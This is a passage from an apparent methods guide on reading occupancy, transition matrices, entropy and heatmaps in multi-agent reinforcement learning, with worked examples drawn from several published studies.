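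The choice of $\alpha$ matters when there are few data. Suppose there are four states, and of 20 departures from one of them, 15 lead to state A and none lead to state B. With $\alpha = 1/4$, the estimated probabilities of moving to A and B are 0.73 and 0.012. With $\alpha = 1$, they are 0.67 and 0.042. In a row without data, every entry is 0.25 for any $\alpha$. Analysts should print the number of departures next to each row so that readers can tell how much of the row comes from the prior.

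Smoothing also gives a positive probability to transitions that the environment's rules forbid. *Estimation and uncertainty of reversible Markov models* (2015) shows this for a uniform prior and proposes a sparse prior, which allows only the transitions that occur in the data. An analyst who knows the rules can instead smooth only the transitions they allow.

### Discounted, finite-episode and long-run occupancy

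The share $\hat d(s)$ estimates finite-episode occupancy, the average share of an episode that the agents spend in $s$. For episodes of $H$ steps, it is

$$d_H(s) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\Pr(s_t = s).$$

When episodes differ in length, the analyst has to choose between the share of all steps spent in $s$ and the average of the episodes' shares. If the agents spend all of a 10-step episode in $s$ and none of a 90-step episode, the share of all steps is 10%, but the average of the episodes' shares is 50%.

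To estimate the discounted occupancy of a state, the analyst weights each visit at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, adds up these weights, and divides by the total weight of all steps. Long-run occupancy is the limit of $d_H(s)$ as $H$ grows.

These measures can differ greatly for the same behaviour. Suppose the agents enter a state at step 50 of a 100-step episode and stay there until the end. The state's finite-episode occupancy is 0.5. With $\gamma = 0.95$, its discounted occupancy is

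$$\frac{\sum_{t=50}^{99} 0.95^t}{\sum_{t=0}^{99} 0.95^t} \approx 0.07.$$

If the agents would have stayed in a state forever without the time limit, that state's long-run occupancy is 1. Discounted occupancy is the right choice for explaining a discounted return, finite-episode occupancy describes what happened in the recording, and long-run occupancy describes where play settles.

The formula for discounted occupancy sums over infinitely many steps, so a truncated episode leaves some of them out. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the steps after the first 100 have only 0.6% of the total weight, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ they have 37%, so the analyst needs longer episodes.

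*Analysis of On-policy Policy Gradient Methods under the Distribution Mismatch* (2025) proves that the difference between discounted and undiscounted occupancy disappears as $\gamma$ approaches 1. For a given $\gamma$, the difference depends on how quickly play approaches its long-run state frequencies. *When Do Off-Policy and On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Align?* (2024) compares the time this takes with $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 20 steps for $\gamma = 0.95$. The difference is small in an engine-replacement problem from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). If the engine starts in the good state, the discounted share of time it spends there is 0.690, and the long-run share is 0.667.

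To estimate long-run occupancy, the analyst can record long episodes and discard the opening steps. If the states are Markov, the analyst can count transitions from the first step, because a frozen policy's transition probabilities are the same at every step. Players in Qin and Etesami's algorithm similarly wait for play to settle before they sample rewards, but count transitions from the first step.

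### When the starting state matters

Long-run occupancy may depend on the starting state. A state is recurrent if play that leaves it is certain to return, and transient otherwise. Recurrent states form classes that play never leaves after entering. If there is only one class, long-run occupancy is the same from every starting state. Lee and Ryu (2026) explain in *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* that when there are several classes, it depends on which one play enters.

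Suppose the shared machine is free at the start, A gets it first with probability 0.6, and whoever gets it keeps it forever. "A holds it" and "B holds it" are then separate classes. A's expected long-run share is 0.6 if the machine starts free, 1 if A starts with it and 0 if B does. "Free" is transient, so its long-run occupancy is 0 even when episodes start there.

Lee and Ryu also point out that the classes depend only on the environment if a policy gives every action a positive probability. Greedy play gives most actions a probability of zero, so it can create new classes. For example, suppose the machine changes hands with probability 0.001 per step when the agents sample their actions, and never when they play greedily. Sampled play has one class and a long-run share of 0.5 for each agent, while greedy play has two classes and a share of 1 for the first holder. Only about 9% of 100-step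 episodes with sampled actions would contain a change of holder, so the recordings would look much like a monopoly even though the long-run shares are equal.

Smoothing can accidentally create the same discrepancy. It makes every transition possible, so the smoothed matrix always has a single long-run distribution. Klimm counts this as an advantage, but a smoothed matrix for the greedy agents would wrongly predict that they eventually share the machine.

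### Sampling error

If 15 of 20 departures from a state lead to the same next state, the estimated transition probability is 0.75. Assuming the departures are independent, the Wilson method, which suits small samples, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.53 to 0.89. With 1,500 of 2,000 departures, the interval would be about 0.73 to 0.77. The precision of the estimate depends on the number of departures from that state, and a state with an occupancy of 0.0002 has only about 20 visits in a recording of 100,000 steps.

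A probability estimated from a count of zero is also uncertain. A transition with a true probability of 0.14 still has about a 5% chance of not appearing in 20 departures.

Occupancy estimates are usually less precise than the number of steps suggests, because the state at one step is often similar to the state before it. In the long-turns pattern, whoever holds the machine keeps it with probability 0.98. Let $\lambda$ be the sum of the two agents' probabilities of keeping the machine, minus 1. The variance of A's estimated share in a long recording is approximately

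$$\frac{1+\lambda}{1-\lambda}$$

times what it would be for independent steps. Here $\lambda = 0.96$ and the ratio is 49, so 10,000 steps provide about as much information as 204 independent ones. The 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points, compared with 1 point when a fair coin decides the holder.

Departures from a given state are independent if the states are Markov and the policies are frozen, but departures from abstract states often aren't. Suppose the 20 departures come from four episodes with five each. In three episodes, all five lead to the same next state, and in the fourth, none do. The estimate is still 0.75, but there are effectively only four observations, so the interval widens to about 0.30 to 0.95.

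### Resampling episodes and training seeds

The bootstrap can account for this dependence if the analyst resamples whole episodes instead of steps. From a recording of 200 episodes, the analyst draws 200 at random with replacement and recalculates the occupancies and transition probabilities. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results for each quantity gives an approximate confidence interval.

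Teodorescu describes another version, which simulates new sequences from the estimated matrix. It becomes unreliable when the matrix contains false zeros, since the missing transitions can't occur in any simulated sequence. Teodorescu addresses this by smoothing the matrix before simulating. Resampling episodes can't produce unseen transitions either, so it would give a transition with a count of zero a misleading interval from 0 to 0.

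Recorded episodes describe only the policies that played them, no matter how many the analyst records. *TANDEM* tests one trained policy per method, so its comparisons apply to those policies, not to what the methods would produce if training were repeated. To draw conclusions about a training method, the analyst needs several training seeds and should resample in two stages, first drawing seeds and then episodes from each chosen seed. A simpler option is to calculate one value per seed and measure how much these values vary. *GARDEN* (2026) does this with ten seeds, dividing the standard deviation of the ten averages by $\sqrt{10}$ to get the standard error.

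*Why2Speak* (2026) shows the risk of relying on one seed. Three training runs that rewarded accuracy produced effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 on a measure of behaviour. Each effect was statistically significant within its own run, but the second had the opposite sign from the other two. Gorsane and colleagues found that a third of the papers in their review had no proper measure of uncertainty, and they recommend a bootstrap that resamples training runs within each task.

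### Pooling different behaviours

The analyst should look at each training run separately before combining them. Pooled occupancy, like averaged reward curves, can hide a monopoly. If A monopolises the machine in half the runs and B in the rest, each has a pooled share of 50%, although no run is evenly split. The pooled transition matrix gives a better hint because it shows that neither agent ever gives up the machine.

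Transition matrices can mislead in the same way. Suppose that in half the runs the agents alternate strictly, so the holder never keeps the machine for the next step, and in the other half they take long turns, so the holder keeps it with probability 0.98. The pooled probability of keeping it is 0.49, which looks like the fair coin even though no run behaves like that.

Klimm's data on political regimes illustrate the problem. The pooled matrix for all countries predicts that about 46% of them will be full democracies in the long run, but separate calculations for particular countries and regions vary widely, with some regions largely democratic and others mostly autocratic.

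Training runs can also split into groups that a small sample misses. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) reports returns from a two-agent game whose players have partly conflicting interests. When the number of seeds rose from seven to ten, the results for four algorithms fell by 59% to 93%. A test for multiple peaks confirmed that the runs of two of these algorithms, MATD3 and MADDPG, formed two clusters. The first seven seeds had apparently come mostly from the better cluster. A third algorithm's results looked similar on a plot, but the test did not support two clusters.

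### Recording within a time step

In some simulators, agents act one after another within a time step, and the simulator outputs the state only after the last action. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis found in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (2026) that this can hide attacks on a computer network. If an attacker compromises a computer and the defender restores it before the step ends, neither the end-of-step state nor the reward shows the attack.

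To detect these attacks, they defined a ground-truth score for each step $t$:

$$\text{Score}_{GT}(t) = \max\left(m_t^{\text{intra}},\, m_t^{\text{end}}\right),$$

where $m_t^{\text{intra}}$ and $m_t^{\text{end}}$ are the numbers of compromised computers during the step and at its end. If the attacker controls three computers during the step and the defender then restores one, the score is 3, although only two remain compromised. Lower scores are better.

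Bates and colleagues ran most of their experiments in Yawning Titan, a simulator, using networks of 2 to 50 computers connected in a line. Only the defender learns. The attacker follows a fixed strategy, attacking in 90% of steps and always succeeding unless a decoy stops it. The defender can scan the network, restore a computer or place a decoy. For each combination of reward function, network size and order of play, they trained 25 defenders with PPO and tested each for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. They also used MiniCAGE, a more complex network of 13 computers. The table shows the average ground-truth scores.

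| Reward per step | Attacker first | Defender first | Random order | All orders | MiniCAGE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive: +1 if no computer is compromised | 0.90 | 0.27 | 6.91 | 2.69 | 1.29 |
| Sparse positive-negative: +1 if none are, −1 if all are | 0.90 | 0.61 | 4.50 | 2.00 | 1.35 |
| Dense negative: −1 per compromised computer | 4.13 | 2.98 | 11.75 | 6.29 | not tested |
| Complex dense negative: the same, plus penalties for actions | 5.65 | 3.99 | 13.24 | 6.21 | 1.41 |
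| Sparse negative: −1 if all computers are compromised | 9.31 | 9.01 | 12.54 | 10.29 | 2.77 |

*The MiniCAGE versions of the rewards differ slightly, and its complex dense reward is the simulator's standard one.

The two rewards given for a clean network produced the best scores. The sparse negative reward did worst, probably because a defender that is improving rarely sees the outcome it should avoid. Bates and colleagues caution that sparse rewards work well here partly because every episode starts with a clean or nearly clean network.

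When the attacker moved first, defenders with the sparse positive reward restored a computer at every step and earned the maximum return of 100. The attacker still held a computer during 90% of the steps (a score of 0.90), but an occupancy table based on end-of-step states would show a clean network 100% of the time, and the transition matrix would show that it always stays clean. When the defender moved first, the average return fell to 93.5 but the score improved to 0.27, because defenders used decoys to prevent attacks. Recording the state after every action, rather than after every step, would make the attacks visible in both summaries, but it requires access to the simulator's internal state, which has no equivalent in a real network.

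One average in the results also describes none of the runs. In the largest network, with the defender moving first, the average score under the sparse positive reward was 1.36. But 23 of the 25 defenders scored a perfect 0, so the other two must have averaged about 17.

In MiniCAGE, the sparse positive and standard rewards led to similar scores, but the attacker got into different parts of the network. Under the sparse positive reward, it gained privileged access to ordinary users' computers about 21 times per episode and to the more important enterprise computers about once. Under the standard reward, those numbers were about 4 and 22. The sparse positive reward did worse on two other measures. The attacker disrupted the main operational server 0.28 times per episode, compared with 0.03 under the standard reward, and the average score in the worst 5% of episodes was 3.11, compared with 2.02.

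## Reading visit frequencies

When the states are places, analysts usually draw occupancy as a heatmap, in which the colour of each cell shows how often agents visited it. A heatmap does not show the order of visits.

### What a heatmap can show

Empty cells may be regions that the agents neglect. *Escaping Local Views* (2026) gives an example from the combat game StarCraft, on a map where agents must go through a narrow passage to reach the enemy. Agents trained with QMIX, a common method for teams that share a reward, crowded at the entrance and rarely got past it. Agents with an additional reward for exploration got through and spread out on the far side. On another map, the exploration reward also led agents to use more of the terrain, and the paper presents this as a sign of better tactics. The heatmap can't establish that, because aimless wandering would also cover more terrain.

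A heatmap with most visits near an agent's starting point indicates inactivity, which may or may not be a problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) describes a team that fetched pellets through a tunnel. Two of the agents stayed at home, which helped prevent congestion. Their heatmaps would look much like those of agents that had learned nothing, so the analyst also needs to know how many pellets the team delivered.

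Heatmaps can also show time spent in unsafe states. *HASARD* (2025), a set of safety tests for single agents, includes a task where the agent must descend a precipice. The heatmaps show that an agent trained with PPO went straight over the edge, while one trained with a safety-constrained variant followed the winding path. But a fall takes only a few steps, so its occupancy is low even if it is fatal. For such brief dangers, it helps to also count how often agents enter the unsafe state.

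The environment's layout can also produce patterns. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) compares two learning algorithms with two planning algorithms. All four produced similar heatmaps, with most visits at key intersections and along the main paths. The learning algorithms had higher visit counts, partly because they succeeded more often, so shares of time are easier to compare than raw counts.

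A random-policy baseline helps separate the effects of layout from those of training. If trained agents spend 8% of their time in a doorway and random agents spend 7%, the doorway's bright colour on the heatmap is little evidence of what the agents learned. In a large building, random agents may never get far from where they start, in which case a simple planning algorithm is a more useful baseline.

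### Coverage and occupancy entropy

Coverage is the share of states that the agents visit at least once. If $N(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$ and $m$ is the number of states the agents could reach, then

$$C = \frac{\text{number of states with } N(s) > 0}{m}.$$

Coverage can only increase as a recording gets longer, so comparisons need recordings of the same length. It also gives a state visited once the same weight as a state visited a thousand times. Occupancy entropy takes the shares into account:

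$$H(d) = -\sum_s d(s)\log_2 d(s),$$

where states with zero occupancy contribute nothing. Entropy is 0 bits if the agents are always in the same state and reaches its maximum, $\log_2 m$ bits, if they divide their time equally among all states.

Coverage and entropy can rank policies differently. Suppose there are four rooms. One agent spends 97% of its time in one room and 1% in each of the others, so its coverage is 100% and its entropy is 0.24 bits. Another agent divides its time equally between two rooms and never enters the other two. Its coverage is 50%, but its entropy is 1 bit.

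*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2019) uses visit counts to choose video clips meant to help people understand a trained agent. In the paper's user study, clips of frequently and infrequently visited states gave viewers an accurate impression of the agent's general ability, while clips of only good or only bad moments could mislead them.

Whether high entropy is desirable depends on the task. A search team should spread out, but a delivery robot that knows the best route should spend most of its time on it. An untrained agent moving at random may have higher entropy than either, and low entropy can come from an efficient routine or from an agent stuck in a corner.

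One alternative is to measure spread only where it is useful. *Dense and Diverse Goal Coverage in Multi Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for a set of goal states $S^+$, with the measure

$$-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{s \in S^+} d(s)^2.$$

For a given total time in goal states, this measure is highest when the agent divides that time equally among them. It also reaches its maximum of 0 when the agent never visits a goal, so it is informative only alongside that total.

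Entropy also depends on whether the analyst calculates it for each episode or for all episodes together. Suppose an agent picks one of two rooms at random at the start of each episode and stays there. The entropy of every episode is 0, but the entropy over many episodes is 1 bit. *Towards Principled Multi-Agent Task Agnostic Exploration* (Zamboni, Mutti and Restelli, 2025) discusses the general rule that the average entropy of recordings with a fixed number of episodes can't exceed the entropy of the expected occupancy. A team can therefore have high entropy overall and still explore very little in any one episode.

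### Joint, per-agent and pooled occupancy

A team has a joint occupancy, over its joint states, and a marginal occupancy for each agent. It also has a pooled occupancy, which Zamboni and colleagues call the mixture distribution. This is the average of the marginal occupancies:

$$\tilde d(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i(s),$$

where $n$ is the number of agents and $d_i$ is the marginal occupancy of agent $i$. A single heatmap of all the agents' positions shows pooled occupancy.

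Suppose agents A and B move between rooms 1 and 2. The table shows four ways they could behave.

| Pattern | Both in 1 | A in 1, B in 2 | A in 2, B in 1 | Both in 2 | Joint entropy | Entropy per agent | Pooled entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always together | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always apart, swapping rooms | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Independent | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
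| Always apart, never swapping | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first three patterns have identical marginal occupancies but different joint ones. Joint entropy is less informative than joint occupancy because it depends only on the sizes of the shares, not on which states have them. For example, it is 1 bit both for agents that are always together and for agents that always swap rooms.

To check for independence, the analyst compares the joint occupancy with the product of the marginal occupancies. Here, independent agents would both be in room 1 $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ of the time. A joint share of 0.5 or 0 shows that their positions are related, though not that they respond to each other. Two agents that start in the same room and both change rooms when a bell rings would always be together, even if neither could see the other.

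Pooled occupancy is the same in all four patterns, so a heatmap combining both agents would look the same for each. Pooled entropy becomes useful when compared with each agent's entropy. In the last row, each agent has an entropy of 0 and the pooled entropy is 1 bit, because the agents have divided the rooms between them.

Zamboni and colleagues prove that the three entropies are related as follows:

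$$\frac{H(d)}{n} \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_i H(d_i) \le H(\tilde d) \le \max_i H(d_i) + \log_2 n \le H(d) + \log_2 n.$$

For two agents, pooled entropy can be at most 1 bit higher than the larger of the two agents' entropies. The last row of the table shows this maximum difference.

A team can have high joint entropy while exploring little. Suppose two agents move around a building with 100 cells. In one case, both wander independently among the same ten cells, spending equal time in each. There are 100 equally likely combinations of positions, so the joint entropy is $\log_2 100 = 6.64$ bits. In the other case, one agent stays on a switch that holds a door open while its partner divides its time equally among all 100 cells. The joint entropy is again 6.64 bits, but the team has explored ten times as many cells. Pooled entropy distinguishes the two cases because it is 3.32 bits for the wanderers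 and 4.28 bits for the team using the switch.

Zamboni and colleagues tested a similar task, "secret room", in which two agents explore two rooms separated by a door that stays open only while an agent stands on one of two switches. The researchers trained agents to maximise joint, per-agent or pooled entropy within a single 50-step episode. With joint entropy, the agents scored well on that measure without exploring the space evenly. With per-agent entropy, they concentrated on a restricted area and had no incentive to help each other explore. With pooled entropy, they divided up the space and explored it more efficiently.

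When the agents then had to learn to reach a goal, those that had first practised maximising pooled entropy learned faster, while practice with per-agent entropy was harmful in short episodes. These experiments are small, with four training runs per condition in the exploration test, but they show that the choice of entropy can affect behaviour.

Joint entropy is also harder to estimate. Zamboni and colleagues give upper bounds on the difference between results from a few episodes and the long-run value. Two agents in a building with 100 cells have 10,000 joint states, and the bound for joint occupancy is about 14 times the bound for pooled occupancy.

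Joint exploration may not require visiting all states equally often. Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer (2026), in *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration*, argue for concentrating on situations where the agents' observations are strongly related. Their method compares how likely an agent's current observation is, given what its teammates observe, with how likely its previous observation would be. They tested it on tasks that give a reward only when enough agents act together. Agents trained this way earned substantially higher returns than agents that maximised only the entropy of their own observations. Combining the new reward with the entropy reward worked better still, so individual exploration was useful but not sufficient.

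### Two earlier uses of heatmaps

In *Emergent Behaviors in Multi-Agent Target Acquisition*, a study for the US Army, Sharma, Zaroukian and colleagues (2022) used heatmaps to examine how an agent evades pursuit. They trained one evader and three pursuers together for 100,000 episodes, froze the evader's policy, and tested it against five teams. One was the team of trained pursuers. The other four were combinations of two scripted types: "chasers", which head for the evader's current position, and "interceptors", which head for the point where they could cut it off.

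Each team played 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. The evader's average radius is its average distance from its mean position during an episode. The arena is 2 units wide.

| Pursuers | Total collisions with the evader | Evader's average radius |
|---|---|---|
| 3 chasers | 144 | 0.50 to 0.55 |
| 2 chasers, 1 interceptor | 907 | 0.50 to 0.55 |
| 1 chaser, 2 interceptors | 1,109 | 0.50 to 0.55 |
| 3 interceptors | 1,377 | 0.50 to 0.55 |
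| 3 trained pursuers | 99,700 | 0.75 to 0.85 |

The evader moved in smaller circles against the scripted teams than against the trained pursuers. Its policy was the same in every test, so the difference came from the pursuers. An agent's heatmap therefore describes how it behaves with particular partners or opponents, and can change when those agents change.

Against the scripted teams, the average radii fell into two groups within the narrow range in the table. This suggests that the evader had two ways of circling and mostly kept to one of them in each episode. If it had divided its time evenly between them in every episode, the averages would have formed a single group. The heatmaps add up all 1,000 episodes, so they can't show which of these happened.

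The four scripted teams were hard to tell apart in the heatmaps, but classification algorithms could distinguish them using the evader's visit counts. Sharma and colleagues tested ten algorithms, all of which identified the pursuers correctly at least 96% of the time. The best reached 98.7%. The researchers also tried grids of 5 × 5, 20 × 20 and 100 × 100 cells. In plots that reduced the counts to three dimensions, the coarsest grid best separated the trained pursuers from the scripted teams. On the finer grids, the trained pursuers merged with one of the scripted teams.

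*Subgoal-based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used heatmaps to investigate a training failure. Three robots start at the top of a 10 × 10 grid and must take ten pieces of rubbish to a recycling station in the bottom right corner. They earn reward for deliveries and lose it at every step and whenever they collide with each other or the rubbish.

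With MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, the reward levelled off at about zero. The reward curve alone does not show whether the robots were doing almost nothing or were making deliveries and losing the same amount through collisions. Heatmaps for each robot showed that the robots mostly stayed near the start, and moved down the grid less in episodes 1,300 to 1,400 than in episodes 200 to 350. Robots trained with the researchers' own method, which divides the task into subgoals, spread out more widely.

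Xu and colleagues attribute the inactivity to the collision penalty, which the robots could avoid by hardly moving. This is plausible, since the step penalty applies whether or not a robot moves and so gives it no reason to stay still. But the heatmaps show only that the robots stayed near the start. The robots might also have failed to discover that deliveries earn reward. Retraining them without the collision penalty would help distinguish these explanations. Both sets of heatmaps also come from training rather than from frozen policies.

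### State coverage in epidemic control

In *Domain-Driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning*, Gaur, Deshkar and colleagues (2025) treated coverage as a measure of quality. They simulated an epidemic in a community of 1,000 people who make their own decisions about things like shopping and wearing masks. The only learner is a policymaker, which sets the dates of lockdowns and vaccination drives once a week for 100 days.

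The state consists of the share of people with mild infections, the share of people in hospital and the share of households in severe financial difficulty. Each share falls into one of five bins, with boundaries at 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%. This gives 125 combinations, but only 45 can occur, partly because the simulation never puts more than 10% of people in hospital. Coverage depends heavily on the denominator, since five visited states are 11% of the 45 possible states but 4% of all 125 combinations.

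Gaur and colleagues compared two learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3, with versions that added uncertainty to the actions, the states or both. They ranked the algorithms on five measures, two of which reward coverage during training. The table shows the top two algorithms and three others from the experiment in which good masks were widely available. In the best state, all three shares are below 5%.

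| Algorithm | States visited, out of 45 | Mean reward in training | Test sequences ending in the best state | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 13 | 2.85 | 35% | 1 |
| TD3, uncertain actions and states | 5 | 2.94 | 100% | 2 |
| DDPG | 5 | 2.94 | 100% | 3 |
| DDPG, uncertain actions and states | 14 | 1.95 | 0% | 4 |
| TD3, uncertain states | 13 | 1.92 | 0% | 5 |

The algorithm with the highest coverage earned about a third less reward than DDPG, and none of its test sequences ended in the best state. Standard TD3 ranked first overall because of its scores on the two coverage measures, although DDPG beat it on all three measures of reward and outcomes.

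Low coverage is expected when a policymaker controls the epidemic, because the policymaker avoids states with many infections or hospital patients. Coverage during training can still help us judge whether an algorithm tried enough alternatives, but not whether the resulting policy is good. When good masks were scarce, one algorithm visited 23 states and earned a mean reward of 2.89, while another visited 7 and earned 2.90.

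### Testing a claim of efficient sweeping

In *Learning to Lead Themselves*, Kamthan (2025) draws much stronger conclusions from a heatmap than it can support. Kamthan used a version of PPO to train three agents, each with its own policy, to cover three landmarks. The heatmap combines the positions of all three agents over 100 episodes. Visits were spread broadly, with frequent returns to the centre and the areas between landmarks. Kamthan concluded that the agents had learned to "efficiently sweep" the space, without the random noise typical of undertrained policies.

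Agents have no reason to sweep in this task. Kamthan used PettingZoo's *Simple Spread* environment. In its source code, the agents' reward depends on the distance from each landmark to the nearest agent, with a penalty for collisions. The best strategy is for each agent to go to a different landmark and stay there.

By default, the environment also places agents and landmarks at random in a square at the start of each 25-step episode. This alone can produce a broad heatmap. Over 100 episodes, three agents have 300 random starting positions. Even if the agents never moved, they would be expected to cover $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or 95%, of the cells in a square divided into 100 cells.

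Several behaviours would therefore produce a broad heatmap:

| Behaviour | Combined heatmap for 100 episodes | One agent's cells in one episode | Time close to a landmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeping | Broad | Many, with few repeats | Brief visits |
| Going straight to a landmark and staying | Broad, with more visits near the centre | A short path, then one cell | Most steps after arrival |
| Moving at random | Broad, with fewer visits near the edges | Few, with many repeats | Little |
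| Never moving | Broad but patchy | One | Almost none, except by chance |

Going straight to a landmark would also explain the frequent visits to the centre, because straight lines between random points in a square cross its middle more often than its edges. Kamthan describes the landmarks as fixed, which is not the default. If they are fixed, agents that went straight to them and stayed should produce three bright spots, although journeys from random starting points would still add visits to some of the area around them.

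A random-policy baseline with the same starting positions and landmarks would show how much of the pattern comes from training. To distinguish sweeping from going straight to a landmark, the analyst also needs a scripted policy that sends each agent directly to a different landmark. The analyst should compare coverage within each episode, because combining episodes makes all these behaviours look alike. A second heatmap could show each agent's position relative to its nearest landmark. Agents that stay at landmarks would produce a sharp peak at the centre, unlike sweeping agents.

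Kamthan reports an average distance of 0.651 between agents, which is smaller than chance would predict. Two random points in a square with sides of length 2 are on average 1.04 apart, and agents standing on three randomly placed landmarks would also average 1.04. The comparison therefore doesn't support Kamthan's interpretation of the distance as intentional spreading.

The success rate is better evidence of learning. Kamthan counts an episode as successful if each landmark has a different agent within 0.1 of it, and reports success in 91% of episodes. Three randomly placed agents would meet this condition at any moment with a probability of about 3 in a million. The success rate supports the claim that agents learned to divide the landmarks among themselves, but it is not evidence of sweeping.

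## Reading transition probabilities

The transition matrix shows what happens after each state, which occupancy does not. An analyst reads the matrix row by row, usually starting with the diagonal.

### Persistence and time per visit

The diagonal entry $P(s,s)$ is the persistence of state $s$, the probability that play stays there for another step. If the states are Markov, a visit lasts exactly $k$ steps with probability $P(s,s)^{k-1}(1-P(s,s))$, and the mean time per visit is

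$$\frac{1}{1-P(s,s)}.$$

In the example of two agents sharing a machine, an agent that keeps it with probability p at each step holds it for an average of 1/(1 − p) steps. This is 50 steps when p is 0.98, 2 steps when a fair coin decides the holder, and 1 step under strict alternation. Under the monopoly, the denominator is zero because A's turn never ends.

Small errors in estimating persistence matter when persistence is high. Raising persistence from 0.50 to 0.51 increases the average visit from 2 steps to 2.04, but raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles the average visit from 50 steps to 100. If an analyst knows only that persistence is between 0.97 and 0.99, the average visit could last anywhere from 33 to 100 steps.

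Averaging the lengths of recorded visits underestimates how long visits last when episodes cut some of them short. With long turns and 100-step episodes, the average recorded visit lasts about 34 steps. The formula still gives 50, because an unfinished visit adds its steps to the count without adding a change of holder.

The mean also does not show how much visit lengths vary. About half of the long turns end within 35 steps, and a few last for hundreds. If the agents instead swapped after exactly 50 steps every time, the persistence would still be 0.98, since 49 of every 50 steps lead to another step with the same holder. A histogram of visit lengths would distinguish the two cases.

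### Cycles and absorbing states

Large entries off the diagonal show where play usually goes when it leaves a state. In a cycle, these entries form a chain that leads back to the start. Suppose three agents pass the machine from A to B to C and back to A, and each handover follows this order with probability 0.9. The probability of a full round in this order is $0.9^3$, or about 0.73.

Comparing how often each transition and its reverse occur shows whether play has a preferred direction. The share of steps on which play moves from $s$ to $s'$ is $d(s)P(s,s')$. If each of three agents passes the machine clockwise with probability 0.6 and anticlockwise with probability 0.4, each holds it a third of the time, but clockwise moves from A to B make up 20% of steps and anticlockwise moves from B to A only 13%. With two states, moves in the two directions always balance in the long run.

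A state is absorbing if its persistence is 1, so play never leaves it. A finished task, a deadlock or a monopoly can be absorbing. An absorbing state is the simplest kind of attractor, which is a state or cycle that play settles into. The matrix gives the average time until play reaches an absorbing state and the probability of reaching each one. Suppose the machine starts free, and at each step A takes it with probability 0.3, B takes it with probability 0.2, and otherwise it stays free. If whoever takes it keeps it forever, the machine stays free for $1/(1-0.5) = 2$ steps on average, and A gets it with probability $0.3/0.5 = 0.6$.

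An estimated persistence of 1 doesn't prove that a state is absorbing. Even if all 300 recorded transitions from it lead back to it, the true average visit could be only 100 steps.

### The stationary distribution

A distribution over states is stationary if another step of play leaves it unchanged. Written as a row vector $d$, it satisfies

$$d = dP, \qquad \sum_s d(s) = 1.$$

With two states, A's share is

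$$d(A) = \frac{P(B,A)}{P(A,B)+P(B,A)}.$$

If A keeps the machine at each step with probability 0.98 and B keeps it with probability 0.96, A has it for $0.04/0.06$, or two thirds, of the time. The average turn lengths, 50 steps for A and 25 for B, give the same answer.

When the transition probabilities give a single recurrent class, there is only one stationary distribution, and it equals the long-run occupancy. If whichever agent has the machine keeps it forever, any division of time between the two agents is a stationary distribution.

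A large difference between the stationary distribution and the recorded occupancy suggests that the episodes ended before play settled, or that there is an error in the counts. How quickly play settles depends on the matrix. If A starts with the machine in the long-turns pattern, the probability that A holds it $t$ steps later is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.96^t$, which is still 0.56 after 50 steps. With the coin, this probability is 0.5 after one step. Under strict alternation, it switches between 0 and 1 forever, although A's long-run share is 0.5.

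The stationary distribution also determines the average time between returns to a state, which is $1/d(s)$ steps. A therefore has the machine once every two steps on average, whether the agents alternate, take long turns or flip a coin. This average gives no information about the order of turns beyond what occupancy provides.

### Entropy rate

The entropy rate combines the whole matrix into one measure of how unpredictable the next state is:

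$$h = -\sum_s d(s)\sum_{s'} P(s,s')\log_2 P(s,s').$$

The inner sum is the uncertainty in one row, and the outer sum weights each row by the time spent in that state. For the long turns, both rows contain 0.98 and 0.02, so the entropy rate is

$$-0.98\log_2 0.98 - 0.02\log_2 0.02 \approx 0.14 \text{ bits}.$$

The table compares it with occupancy entropy, the uncertainty about the holder for someone who doesn't know who held the machine before.

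| Pattern | Mean length of A's turns | Occupancy entropy | Entropy rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly by A | Never ends | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strict alternation | 1 step | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Long turns | 50 steps | 1 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Fair coin | 2 steps | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column shows how many bits of information the current holder provides about the next one. It is highest under strict alternation and zero with the coin. It is also zero under the monopoly, because the holder never changes.

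A low entropy rate means that play is predictable, not that it is fair or efficient. The monopoly and strict alternation both have an entropy rate of 0 bits, so the analyst needs occupancy to tell them apart.

Entropy rates are comparable only when the states and the step length are the same. If an analyst recorded the long turns only at every tenth step, the holder would appear to keep the machine with probability 0.83, and the entropy rate would rise from 0.14 to 0.65 bits even though the agents' behaviour had not changed.

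### Surprisal in the Battle of the Exes

A study of human players shows how two groups can match in rewards and fairness but differ in their transitions. Hawkins and Goldstone (2016), in *The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments*, recruited 284 pairs of people online to play Battle of the Exes, a game named after a story about two former partners who both want to go to the better of two coffee shops but don't want to meet there.

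Each player steers a marker towards one of two targets. One target pays 1 cent and the other pays 2 cents in the low-stakes version or 4 cents in the high-stakes version. Each player earns the amount their target pays, unless both go to the same target, in which case neither earns anything. The computer randomly assigns the higher payoff to one of the targets in each round. Low-stakes pairs played 60 rounds and high-stakes pairs played 50.

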